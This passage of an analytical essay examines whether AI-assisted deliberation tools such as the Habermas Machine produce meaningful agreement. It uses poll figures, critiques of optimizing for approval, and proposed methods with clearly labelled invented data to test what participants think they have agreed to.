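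The rule that a statement needed approval in two-thirds of the districts is less demanding than it sounds. If a district approves when at least three of its five participants do, and people in all districts are alike, about 59% approval nationwide would be enough. The reported agreement is much stronger. If two parties are equally large and 80% of all their members agree, at least 60% of each party must agree.

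Outsiders would probably approve of the ideals too, because ordinary polls on similar subjects get similar results. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of respondents called believing in freedom, justice and equality important to being American. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 86% of registered voters support the country's founding principles. The questions differ, but the similar figures suggest that the high agreement comes more from the subject than from the AI's wording or the weeks of conversation.

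Some of the ideals do take a position. One defines equality as the same opportunity to succeed and rejects a guarantee of the same results. People who accept that definition could still disagree about school funding or inheritance tax. The only ideal that no district opposed, adapted from Martin Luther King Jr., says that we should be judged by our character and not by the color of our skin. Opponents of affirmative action often quote King's line to support their position, but supporters reject that reading, so near-universal approval of the sentence doesn't settle the disagreement over the policy.

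When Rasmussen presented the declaration, a woman in the audience raised this objection. According to Power 107, she said it was great to hear about agreement on "very general, feel-good kinds of claims," but wondered how the same people would line up on gun control, immigration and January 6. Rasmussen replied that participants had doubted they would find common ground with anyone, and were shocked at how much they found on different topics.

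His reply describes how participants felt about the process. Other figures support it, such as the Napolitan Institute's (2025) report that 94% felt represented in the conversation. But people can feel represented and pleasantly surprised while still disagreeing about guns, so the reply doesn't answer the question.

Another poll by Rasmussen, from December 2025, shows what can happen when people have to choose. He asked 1,000 registered voters whether freedom or equality was more important. Napolitan News Service's *66% Say Freedom Is More Important Than Equality* (2025) gives these results:

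| | Freedom | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 81% | 14% |
| Democrats | 52% | 44% |
| All voters | 66% | 28% |

The parties differ by about 30 points on the two ideals that the declaration celebrates together. The parties can value both and rank them differently without contradiction. But governments often have to decide which matters more in a particular case, and 58% of the voters saw a conflict between the two.

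### Is agreement the right goal?

A discussion doesn't have to end in agreement, and *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the Habermas Machine's design overemphasizes it. The article also objects that members take part alone and in private, and can do little except write opinions and rate statements. On this view, raising approval further could make deliberation worse.

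The strength of the last complaint depends on how people use the machine. Members can criticize a draft, but they don't write the statement or argue with each other. The students in *Agora* did more of the work. They wrote every policy themselves and used the AI to learn about other people's views. But they still had a number to maximize, and some responded by hiding what they meant.

Defenders of the machine can reply that people may endorse a fair account of a disagreement. Suppose the group discussing smoking gets this statement: "Four of us want a ban only in public places. One of us wants it at home too, to protect children." All five could strongly agree with it without giving up their positions, and a council would learn more from it than from a sentence about balancing health and freedom.

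This is a good defense of the method, but it makes the approval figures harder to interpret. A high agreement rating could mean that members accepted a compromise, recognized an accurate description of their dispute, or saw nothing to object to.

### What do readers think they have agreed to?

Researchers could find out by asking a second question after each rating. For the school streets, they could ask everyone who approves of a statement whether it calls for a lower speed limit. Here are invented answers for two of the statements:

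| | Drivers who say yes | Other residents who say yes | Chance that a driver and another resident give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague statement | 25% | 80% | 35% |
| Specific statement | 96% | 97% | 93% |

For the vague statement, the chance that both approving residents say yes is 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%, and the chance that both say no is 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. The other 65% of pairs disagree about what they have approved.

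Combining the answers with the approval rates reverses the ranking. If we pick one driver and one other resident at random, the chance that both approve of the vague statement and read it the same way is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.35, or 32%. For the specific statement it is 0.64 × 0.76 × 0.93, or 45%.

People can interpret a statement the same way and still prefer different policies, so researchers could also ask them to choose between policies, such as keeping the limit at 30, lowering it during school hours or lowering it all day. Asking before and after they read the statement would show whether their choices moved closer together. A control group that read only the vague statement would show how much of that change would have happened anyway.

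Researchers could also require every candidate statement to be specific, for example by naming a speed limit and the hours when it applies, and then choose the one with the highest predicted approval. They would need to apply the same requirement to the human baseline, because otherwise the human writer could win with a pleasant but vague statement. People who score the statements for content shouldn't know who wrote them or how popular they were.

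A rule like this would reject an honest account of a disagreement, so such accounts need a different test. Researchers could show the statement to outsiders, ask them what each side wants and why, and have members of each side mark the answers. Outsiders would have to guess if the statement were vague, but if they can describe the dispute correctly, they have learned something from it, even though it recommends no policy.
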